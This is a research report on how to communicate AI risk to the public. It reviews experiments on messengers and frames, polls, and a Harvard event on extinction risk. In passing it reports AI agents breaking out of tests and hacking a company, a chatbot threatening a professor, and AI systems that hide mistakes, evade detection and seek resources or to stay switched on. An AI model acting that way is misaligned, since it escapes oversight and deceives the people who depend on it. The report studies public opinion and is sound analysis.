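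One group read nothing, and four groups of about 430 people each read a paragraph on AI and the environment. The positive paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in buildings. The negative one said that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Each paragraph came in two versions. One version of the negative paragraph introduced its evidence with "According to an analysis recently published by a scientist" and linked to a journal. The other used "According to a recent news article" and linked to a news site. Both mentioned their source again in a later sentence, and the wording was otherwise the same.

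The table shows how far each version moved people compared with reading nothing, on scales from −100 to +100.

| Text and outcome | Scientist | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative: AI is good for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Positive: wants stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.5 | −6.0 |
| Negative: wants stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 |
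| Positive: wants subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 |
| Negative: wants subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | −4.5 | −8.1 |

The text's content moved beliefs about the environment by 20 to 30 points, while changing its source moved them by 2 points at most. Yet before reading anything, people in the comparison group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47.

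The source made a statistically significant difference to one outcome. The positive text made people keener on an AI-enabled fridge, and the scientist's version did so by 9 points more. This is probably luck, because there were 28 comparisons between the sources (14 outcomes for each of two texts), and chance alone would make one or two of them significant.

The negative text raised support for stricter rules whether it cited a scientist or the news, but the increase was statistically significant only with the scientist. The two versions differ by about 4 points, and with 430 people in each group the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. It therefore can't settle whether a scientist is somewhat better at winning support for a law. Confirming a 4-point advantage would take about 1,900 people per version. For beliefs about the environment, the experiment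 shows that the source mattered much less than the content.

The text also gave participants few cues about the source. They saw no name, photograph or biography, and anyone who skimmed could have missed the few words that differed between versions. The abstract describes a comparison between a scientist and a journalist, but no journalist appears in the text. The news version quoted the same precise figures as the scientist version, so some readers may have assumed that a scientist had produced them. A video of Anna Reid speaking to the camera would be a much stronger test.

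One sentence in the paper's discussion section says that the messenger generally did affect the results, but the abstract and results section say the opposite. The researchers probably left out a "not", so the sentence isn't reliable to quote.

Brodeur and colleagues planned to check whether people who trust scientists more also respond more to the scientist, a direct test of the link between trust and persuasion, but they left that analysis for later. They cite an earlier experiment by Hafner and colleagues, in which four messengers with different levels of knowledge and trustworthiness promoted energy-efficient heating. The choice of messenger made no difference there either, but the framing made a substantial one. Both studies concern energy, and people may have less reason to consider who is speaking about energy than who is telling them that AI could kill them.

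*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment in which 635 adults saw a mock post from the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Half of the posts described a visible risk and half an invisible one. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, and they rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing it.

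Zhang has released the raw data with a description of the study's design but no findings. With about 106 people for each of the six sources, the study can reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more on an evenly split yes-or-no question. It measured credibility, fear and trust, but not support for any policy.

### What people think of AI scientists

There is more evidence about the reputation of scientists than of other messengers. Americans generally trust scientists, but they trust AI scientists less. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. Higher scores are more favorable, so a low score for unintended consequences means that people expect them.

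| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The abstract attributes the poor rating of AI scientists to fear of unintended consequences, where they scored lowest. But the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness than for unintended consequences (0.59 points against 0.52), and just as large for shared values. The gap for competence was only 0.26. People seem to doubt AI scientists' motives more than their competence, which is a problem for campaigners who choose a scientist for her expertise.

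It is less clear whether these doubts would apply to Dr Reid. When asked about AI scientists, most people probably think of those who build the technology, so a professor who warns against it may seem like an exception. Walter and colleagues didn't ask about scientists who criticise AI. More encouragingly, they found that political ideology made much less difference to views of AI scientists than to views of climate scientists.

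*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey, suggests that people who respect science aren't especially alarmed about AI. It questioned 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how far they accept science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Among those who accepted it most, 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of those who accepted it least. The most accepting group was also much more likely to support AI research (75% compared with 50%). These results suggest that scientists who warn about AI would have a sympathetic audience with many people still to persuade, but the survey didn't test such warnings.

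University researchers were the most trusted source of guidance on AI safety specifically in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published. Other trusted sources included international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. That share rose to one in four among the quarter of adults who knew most about what AI can already do, so the best-informed adults are also hard to reach through any spokesperson.

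Scientists who speak for a campaign will usually be unknown to the public. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites surveys showing that Americans struggle to name any living scientist. The paper also finds that speaking about risk on a contested subject changes how people see a scientist's politics and credibility. A scientist may therefore become less useful to a campaign the longer they speak for it.

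### Executives and people who have left

Americans distrusted technology executives before most Americans had formed a view on AI. In August 2023, 82% of voters said they didn't trust the executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters still don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest.

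Two polls from 2026 rated the executives individually. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, reports a May survey of 1,566 registered voters in which all eight executives had more critics than admirers. The gap was 3 points for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 33 for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 51 for Sam Altman of OpenAI and 66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* covers a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34. A majority distrusted each leader to act responsibly on AI, including 65% for Nadella, about 70% for Altman and Zuckerberg, and 76% for Amodei.

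Amodei therefore did better than Altman and Zuckerberg in the first poll and worse in the second. Respondents' ages and the answer options may explain some of the difference. Nadella's trust and distrust shares add up to 100%, so the young respondents probably couldn't answer "don't know". Those who had never heard of Amodei would then have had to choose, and many presumably chose distrust. In a net rating, people who don't know an executive count for neither side, which pulls a little-known executive towards zero. Neither poll can establish which executive is most credible.

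Neither poll included a question about warnings, and voters who distrust an executive don't necessarily reject his warnings. A voter may dismiss Altman's warnings because he profits from AI, or she may distrust him because he says the technology is dangerous and builds it anyway, in which case she has already accepted the warning. Engagious tested a script built on executives' warnings and it didn't convince conservatives, but the next script differed in too many other ways to show whether the executives were the reason.

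Distrust of company executives isn't universal. About 15% of adults in Bryson Gillette's survey knew little about what AI can do. They trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers for guidance on safety, and they were less worried than other adults about most of the risks. A warning from an executive might reach some of the people who most need convincing, but the survey didn't test one.

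According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. If he is right, a campaign would gain little by replacing an executive with a government official as its spokesperson. In the Veleonis poll, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

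Former employees are more interesting because they have inside knowledge and have made a visible sacrifice. The two lists of executives don't include them, and neither Brodeur and colleagues nor Zhang used them as a source.

### Parents, veterans and clergy

Neither of those experiments used a parent, teacher, doctor, veteran, national-security official or member of the clergy as a source. Campaigners most often suggest these spokespeople as alternatives to technologists.

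The one relevant number for clergy is Pope Leo's net rating of +34 in an NBC News poll that found AI unpopular, as reported in Blaze Media's opinion column *AI’s PR is in the toilet*. The pope is evidently well liked, but the poll didn't ask whether voters would take his advice on AI. His rating is weak evidence of how a local pastor or rabbi would fare, and it doesn't show how people who dislike the Catholic Church would react to an appeal from its leader.

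Parents have told their stories to Congress, but a hearing has no comparison group, so it can't show whether hearing from a parent changes people's views. Tests of messages about harm to children can't show this either, because the messages don't have to come from a parent. In the ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, the closest message to a parent's testimony was the first-person story about AI as a therapist, whose speaker was anonymous. Bryson Gillette's summary of whom people trust on AI safety mentions neither parents nor veterans.

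Some people suspect that messengers' demographics matter as well as their jobs. They think the public has mostly heard about AI risk from nerdy white men, and that people from other groups conclude the subject isn't for them. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, who run a series of surveys on American attitudes to AI, agreed that this would be worth studying and said an experiment would be fairly easy.

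They also doubted the theory because of their own survey results. If a mostly male group of messengers had put women off, women should be less concerned than men, but they were more supportive of a pause on AI and of regulation, and more inclined to expect harm. Eom and colleagues similarly found that 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

This weakens the theory but does not refute it. Women may have other reasons to be wary of AI, and might be even more worried if they had heard about it from women. The surveys compare men with women, but the theory is about how the same women would respond to different messengers. The finding on gender also does not cover race, religion or class.

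### Why a trusted person may not persuade

A widely trusted speaker may persuade few people, because those who trust her may already agree with her. In a hypothetical example, a professor and an executive each tell 1,000 people that companies should have to test AI systems for safety.

| Out of 1,000 people | Professor | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the speaker | 700 | 300 |
| Trust the speaker and already want the tests | 620 | 150 |
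| Trust the speaker and don't yet want them | 80 | 150 |
| Change their minds, if one in ten of that last group does | 8 | 15 |

More than twice as many people trust the professor as trust the other speaker, but the professor persuades about half as many. The example assumes that speakers can persuade only people who trust them and that both speakers are equally convincing to those people. Real audiences won't fit these assumptions exactly, but it is plausible that trust and agreement overlap, since Bryson Gillette found that people who were content for AI development to continue as it is also favoured letting technology companies decide about it.

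The results from Brodeur and colleagues suggest another reason. Their participants trusted scientists 27 points more than the news media, but the two sources shifted their views about equally. When people read a specific and surprising claim, such as the comparison with Ireland's electricity, the claim itself may account for most of the change in their views.

Trust may still matter outside a paid survey, where people are free to ignore a message. People might listen to a pastor they trust but ignore a professor, even if both would be equally persuasive to people who had to listen. To measure this, a study would have to let participants leave and record how many do so for each messenger.

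### Crossing five messengers with four frames

A researcher could test which messenger suits which harm by pairing each of the five kinds of spokesperson with each of four frames: extinction, security, jobs and harm to children. Each participant would see one of the 20 resulting messages.

The number of participants needed depends on the question. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is about 10 percentage points. Twenty groups of that size would total 7,880 people. Persuasive messages rarely move policy support by 10 points, so the other rows of the table use the formula from the British trial to calculate the sample needed to detect a 4-point difference.

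| What the researcher wants to detect | People per version | Total for 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| One version beats another by 10 points | 394 | 7,880 |
| One messenger beats another by 4 points, averaged over the four frames | about 613 | about 12,250 |
| One version beats another by 4 points | 2,450 | 49,000 |
| One messenger's lead over another is 4 points larger for one harm than for a different harm | 4,900 | 98,000 |

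The second row needs relatively few participants because each one counts towards two comparisons. Someone who reads a veteran's message about jobs helps to measure the effects of both veterans and jobs, so the data on each messenger come from four groups. The last row needs many more because it compares two differences, and chance affects all four groups involved. Adding a group that reads nothing increases each total by about 5%.

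An experiment that ranks messengers and frames separately would need 12,250 people, only slightly more than Battiston and colleagues used. Most campaign groups could not run an experiment large enough to match messengers to harms unless the differences are big. A more realistic version would test only the professor and the mother, on extinction and jobs. It would need 4,900 people in total to detect an 8-point difference between the mother's advantage over the professor on one harm and her advantage on the other.

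The researcher would also need several people of each kind. If the only veteran is an older man with a deep voice and the only parent is a young woman, a difference in how persuasive they are could come from age, sex or voice. Showing each participant one of, say, six veterans chosen at random would help average out these individual differences.

Campaigners match messengers to frames on purpose, so the two tend to vary together unless a study tests each messenger with each frame. A mother speaks about chatbots and children, a general about weapons, and a computer scientist about losing control of AI, so a video's success could be due to the messenger or the frame.

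Trippenbach and colleagues write that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement appears to have been the most successful effort to attract public and media attention to AI risk. They see little strong evidence that it, or other warnings from authority figures, increased public interest in regulation, and they blame the extinction frame. But many people distrust the researchers and executives who signed the statement, so the messengers could be the reason instead. Researchers could test this by attributing the same statement to parents or bishops. To test the effect of the frame, they could have the original signatories warn about jobs.

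## Real incidents and demonstrations compared with abstract arguments

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't describe anything an AI system had done. Since the summer of 2026, campaigners have had dramatic examples and have to decide how much to rely on them. One position is that people need a case they can picture, and the other is that a sound general argument lasts longer because it still holds if one example turns out to be wrong.

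### Two ways to use half a minute

Suppose Anna Reid, the fictional professor, has half a minute to explain how people might lose control of AI. She could describe an incident:

> In July, AI agents broke out of a closed test and hacked another company.

Or she could give a reason to expect such incidents:

> Companies reward AI systems for good results. A system that hides its mistakes earns the same reward as one that makes none, and engineers can't reliably tell which one they have built.

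The listener only has to believe that the incident happened. The incident also counters the complaint that loss of control is science fiction, which may be why Engagious' groups were more receptive to a script containing the Hugging Face attack. But the listener may conclude only that one company was careless and should build a better test environment. Opponents can also dispute the facts, and some already blame the attack on human errors. If they won that dispute, a campaign that relied on this one event would have little evidence left.

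The general argument covers systems that nobody has built yet, and it does not depend on any one of Reid's examples. However, the listener has to follow several steps, and can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of them. For example, someone who thinks AI will understand what people want because it learned from human writing may see no reason to worry about hidden mistakes.

Whether real incidents and demonstrations work better than abstract arguments probably depends on what the listener doubts. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes an objection he kept hearing from friends and family, that people always fear new technology and the catastrophe never comes. An incident may not persuade people who think this, because the world survived the incident too. Wilson told them that past escapes don't guarantee future ones, or that nuclear risks fell because people worried about them.

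Others said that a machine has no desires, so it has no reason to turn on anyone. Wilson explained that having more resources and staying switched on help a system achieve almost any goal, so it might pursue both without wanting anything in the human sense. He thought these explanations often worked, but he was judging from conversations with people who liked him, and he jokes that some may have been too polite to tell him to stop.

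### An hour of argument at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026 is a fair test of whether a general argument can change people's views at all. Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people who work on AI safety, so the audience heard objections as well as the argument.

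Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The table covers the 89 people who answered both surveys.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
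| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the change, and the 6-point rise in the mean is a better summary. People chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median jumped because the middle answer moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

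The average estimate rose more among people who had heard less about the arguments, by 12 points among those with a little prior familiarity, 10 among those with a moderate amount and 3 among those with a great deal. These groups started with similar estimates, so the less familiar people didn't just have more room to rise. Among the ten people who claimed expert-level exposure to the arguments, the average fell by 4 points. Kestin and Soares suggest that these people could get more out of the objections, such as the point about AI learning from human writing. That is possible, but only two of the ten changed their answer, which is too few to need an explanation.

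The audience had also chosen to attend and was unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 national poll in which 70% of voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did. Those undergraduates would have had more room to become worried, but might also have been harder to persuade.

There was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher estimate. The matched sample may also overstate the event's effect, because 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey didn't complete the second. If all 40 would have repeated their first answer, the average rise was about 4 points rather than 6. It would be lower still if some of them left because they disliked the talk.

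Soares also had an interest in the result, because he co-wrote both the book he was discussing, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the paper on how well the evening worked. The survey was anonymous, so he couldn't easily have influenced individual answers. But authors choose what to emphasise, and the abstract gives the rise in the median without the smaller rise in the mean. The paper does publish both figures and lists most of the weaknesses described here. Both surveys told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates but made little difference to the change between them.

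The event therefore gives limited support to the general argument. An hour of that argument moved about a third of a sympathetic audience, four months before the Hugging Face attack gave speakers a vivid example. Kestin and Soares didn't run a comparison evening built around an incident, so their study can't show which kind of talk would have moved more people.

### Stories, scenarios and demonstrations

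Comparing types of argument requires giving different ones to different people. Early public work on messages about AI risk includes the Existential Risk Observatory's study of communication to the American and Dutch public, and a small pilot by Wilson. He adapted four texts from writing he had found useful with sceptics, and assigned each of 100 Americans to read one of them.

The expert text described the worries of prominent scientists and technologists. Another text explained why AI systems take their goals too literally and why they might seek resources. In the analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. In the story, set in the future, companies keep training away bad behaviour, and the systems learn to avoid getting caught.

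Afterwards, readers said whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risk and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less) through 0 (no change) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Average time on the survey | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
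| The eight-year-old's company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The story ranked first on both questions, which fits the view that people need something to picture. But the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Each text had only 25 readers, five of them Wilson's friends or relatives. If the gap in concern between the story and the literal-goals text is really 0.64 points, a repeat study would need nearly 50 readers per text to detect it reliably, and nearly 190 if the true gap is half as large.

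The story was also the longest text, so its readers spent more time thinking about the danger. It also isn't a clean example of a concrete message compared with abstract ones, because the literal-goals text mentions the same two real incidents, in which a Microsoft chatbot threatened a philosophy professor and a Meta system for scientists invented research papers. The story ranked first on concern and the literal-goals text ranked last, so mentioning those incidents wasn't enough to make a text alarming.

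Wilson is more confident about his other finding, that a three-minute text can raise concern, which he calls definitive. After reading the text, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. The study's design helped produce those figures. Each question offered one "less" option and three "more" options, and there was no control group. Readers also had to judge how much their own views had changed, which Graham and Coppock's experiments show people do badly.

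Wilson also supports the finding with Cohen's f, which was 0.228 for concern. Cohen's f measures how much responses differ between the four texts relative to how much they differ among readers of the same text. It would be zero if average concern were the same for all four texts. The pilot is useful for choosing which texts to test next, and Wilson says he wants to run larger studies and compare text with audio and video.

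He also makes a historical case for stories. In his account, nuclear war was an abstract fear for policymakers in the 1950s until protests and works such as the film *Dr. Strangelove* put pressure on them, which led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the film came out in 1964, after the treaty. It may have affected later treaties, though those had so many other causes that we can't tell how much.

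Longer scenarios, such as AI 2027, tell this kind of story in far more detail. The detail could make a scenario easier to picture, but it also gives critics more predictions to check, and a scenario with specific dates can look wrong even if the danger is real. A result from a four-minute text may not apply to one that takes an hour to read.

An official who watches an AI system deceive its user in a live demonstration will find this more convincing than a prediction, but she also knows that somebody set it up and may wonder how many attempts it took. To test whether watching matters, a researcher could randomly assign half of a group of officials to see the demonstration and the other half to read an account of the same behaviour. If both halves changed their views equally, campaigners could use written accounts instead of live demonstrations.

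### Whether the summer's incidents moved national opinion

The most relevant national poll shows almost no change in views on AI risk after the summer of 2026, when AI agents repeatedly broke out of tests, although a shift might be expected if incidents change minds. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025 (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

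Comparing the 58% and 62% figures could wrongly suggest a rise in fear that AI could risk humankind's future, because they seem to describe different groups. The 58%, reported by Government Technology, apparently comes from the August 2025 poll, which covered 4,446 adults according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). It therefore seems to describe all adults, while the 62% describes registered voters. Reuters' comparison used only voters.

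Opinion about AI did worsen, but much of the change came before the incidents. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports that 55% of adults in Quinnipiac University's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points, to 70%. A Quinnipiac poll published at the end of September, after the incidents, again found more people expecting harm than good in their daily lives. Worry about jobs and electricity bills may have changed opinion more than any single event, though a hack on a software company is also unlikely to change what people expect AI to do in their daily lives.

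Negative answers to another Reuters/Ipsos question did rise. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of adults in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, a 3-point difference could easily be chance.

**Perhaps few people had heard of the incident.** Most participants in Engagious' August groups didn't know about the Hugging Face attack. But by 20 September, 69% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. That is a separate story from the attack, and people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but it suggests that warnings about AI were reaching most of the country before the October poll.

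Even a well-known incident might leave no visible trace in a poll. Suppose that half of voters had heard about the attack, and that it convinced one in ten of those who didn't already think AI could get out of control:

0.5 × 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.019, or about 2 points

Two polls of 1,000 voters each can reliably detect only a change of about 6 points or more. The flat trend therefore rules out a very large effect on the whole country, but the story could still have shifted the views of people who heard it by enough to matter to a campaigner.

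Concern was already high, but it had room to rise. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported in May that 61% of adults believed AI could threaten civilisation, though the question was slightly different. The 62% in the October poll was not a ceiling, since 84% of voters in the same poll called AI a threat to American workers. In Government Technology's figures, only 20% disagreed that AI could risk humankind's future and 22% neither agreed nor disagreed, so agreement could have risen by 10 points without anyone who disagreed changing their mind.

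The question may be too coarse, which seems the most likely of the three explanations. It asks whether something *could* happen, so a voter who put the chance of disaster at 2% in 2025 and now puts it at 40% may have said yes both times.

The Harvard survey has a small version of this problem. If Kestin and Soares had asked only the agree-or-disagree question about global priority, they would have missed most of what changed.

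A poll for Politico gave respondents more levels of risk to choose from. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of adults in mid-September thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Those shares total 63%, close to the Reuters/Ipsos figure, so the people who answered yes in that poll probably ranged from mildly uneasy to certain. One poll can't show a trend, but repeating the Politico question may show people moving between levels.

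An average can also hide change within one group. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults in November, 43% did. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The fear that looks stable in the Reuters/Ipsos poll therefore grew substantially among liberals. This rise can't be attributed to the summer's incidents, because it was measured over three years and may have happened before any of them.

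A pollster could separate these explanations by asking the same people a graded question every month, along with which incidents they had heard of. If estimates rose only among people who had newly heard of an incident, that would be much better evidence than a rise in the national average. It still wouldn't be proof, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

### What AI researchers find convincing

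Campaigners who want researchers to speak up need to know whether the same messages work on researchers. Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested this in December 2022, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (ML is machine learning, the method behind modern AI). The person who recommended their work in reply to Yanni warned that a test on researchers might be of little use for planning public outreach.

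The two audiences differ more clearly in how likely they think disaster is. Kestin and Soares took their probability question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, while the Harvard audience started at about 50% on both measures. Much of that gap comes from who attended and from the added words about unimpeded development, so it is weak evidence of how an average member of the public would compare with an average researcher.

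The mean and median estimates for researchers are also useful to anyone writing a message that cites experts. The mean is three times the 5% median because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Wilson's expert text said that most researchers saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, but a sceptic could use the same survey to say that half of them put the chance at 5% or less.

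The expert text also included the claim that people who know more about AI are generally more worried about catastrophe. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well arrived no more worried than newcomers. This doesn't refute the claim, because someone can know the arguments without knowing the technology, but Anna Reid should probably leave the claim out of her half-minute.

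## Whether alarming messages cause backlash, fatalism or suspicion of hype

Messages about extinction came last in the American ranking test and in the British trial, but a message can be less effective than others and still help. Some critics argue that warnings of catastrophe do harm by distracting people from the damage AI already does, making listeners reject the message, leaving them feeling that nothing can be done, or advertising the companies that build the technology.

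Only the claim about distraction has had a large, direct test. Much of the evidence on the other claims comes from health campaigns, where the audience can usually do something about the danger.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

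The critics assume that people have a limited amount of worry, so a story about extinction leaves less for biased software or faked images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments during 2024. They recruited different people for each: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

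Chance decided which of four groups each person joined:

- One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity.
- One read five about immediate dangers.
- One read five about AI's benefits.
- One read nothing.

The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in writing style.

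The February study mainly measured AI's *capability* to cause various problems. But the researchers had asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one, and they realised that answers might mix up how probable a harm was with how serious it was. In May they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the harm would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be). The June study used all three measures.

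The table shows how the extinction headlines changed answers compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, after adjusting for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
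| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
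| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The changes were 0.25 on the five-point scale, about 6% of its length, and 0.31 on the ten-point scale, about 3%.

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. Six of the seven rose, although only the February increase was clearly larger than chance would explain. The seventh, impact in May, fell, but the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in June. Calculated from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.2 on a ten-point scale would hardly matter to a campaigner.

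The May and June results for impact still differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in May were British and none in June were, so extinction stories may distract British people a little from present harms. The June study also measured impact more reliably, because every participant rated all the statements about present harms, whereas in May each rated only one, chosen at random.

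Hoes and Gilardi also say that people worry much more about immediate risks than existential ones. Respondents did rate immediate risks much higher on capability and likelihood, but they gave both kinds about the same score for impact. This is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. The scale stops at 10, which may have left respondents no room to show how much worse extinction would be, or they may not have taken the prospect literally.

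The researchers probably did not want to clear extinction warnings of the charge that they distract from present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post defending such warnings, complains that Hoes called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. She was also careful about its scope, saying in a University of Zurich article that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

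Her caution is justified, because a survey respondent can rate both extinction and job losses 9, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, accepting that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Public surveys can't measure these effects on institutions, so testing for them would mean counting hearings, grants and laws before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

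### Does fear make people reject the message?

A frightened person can try to reduce either the danger or the fear. In 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach published an experiment in which American high-school students heard lectures on tooth decay, ranging from mild to gruesome. The mildest lecture changed the students' habits most. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified: inattention, aggression towards the speaker, and avoidance, such as forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

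Later researchers tried to work out when people react like this. The best-known account is the extended parallel process model, which *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes as a combination of several earlier theories. It works as follows:

1. The listener judges the threat by asking how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor, she ignores the message.
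2. If the threat seems serious, she asks whether the recommended response would work and whether she is able to carry it out.
3. If she answers yes to both, she deals with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.
4. If she doesn't, she deals with her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or rejecting the message.

The professor's advertisement from the start of this report does badly on this model.

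| What the listener needs to believe | What Anna Reid's message offers |
|---|---|
| The harm would be severe | It would kill every person on Earth |
| It could well happen to me | It "could" happen, with no date or probability |
| The response would work | Companies must prove that a system is safe, but nobody knows how to control these systems |
| I can do something | Nothing, since only Congress can act |

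The message could hardly describe a worse threat, and its first sentence gives the listener a reason to doubt the remedy in its last.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) is the best meta-analysis of frightening messages, pooling results from 127 articles and 27,372 people. The messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. On a question that splits people evenly, that would be like moving agreement from 50% to about 61%. The messages worked better when they said that the recommended action would be effective, as the model predicts. But the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against the model's claim that threat without a remedy drives people away.

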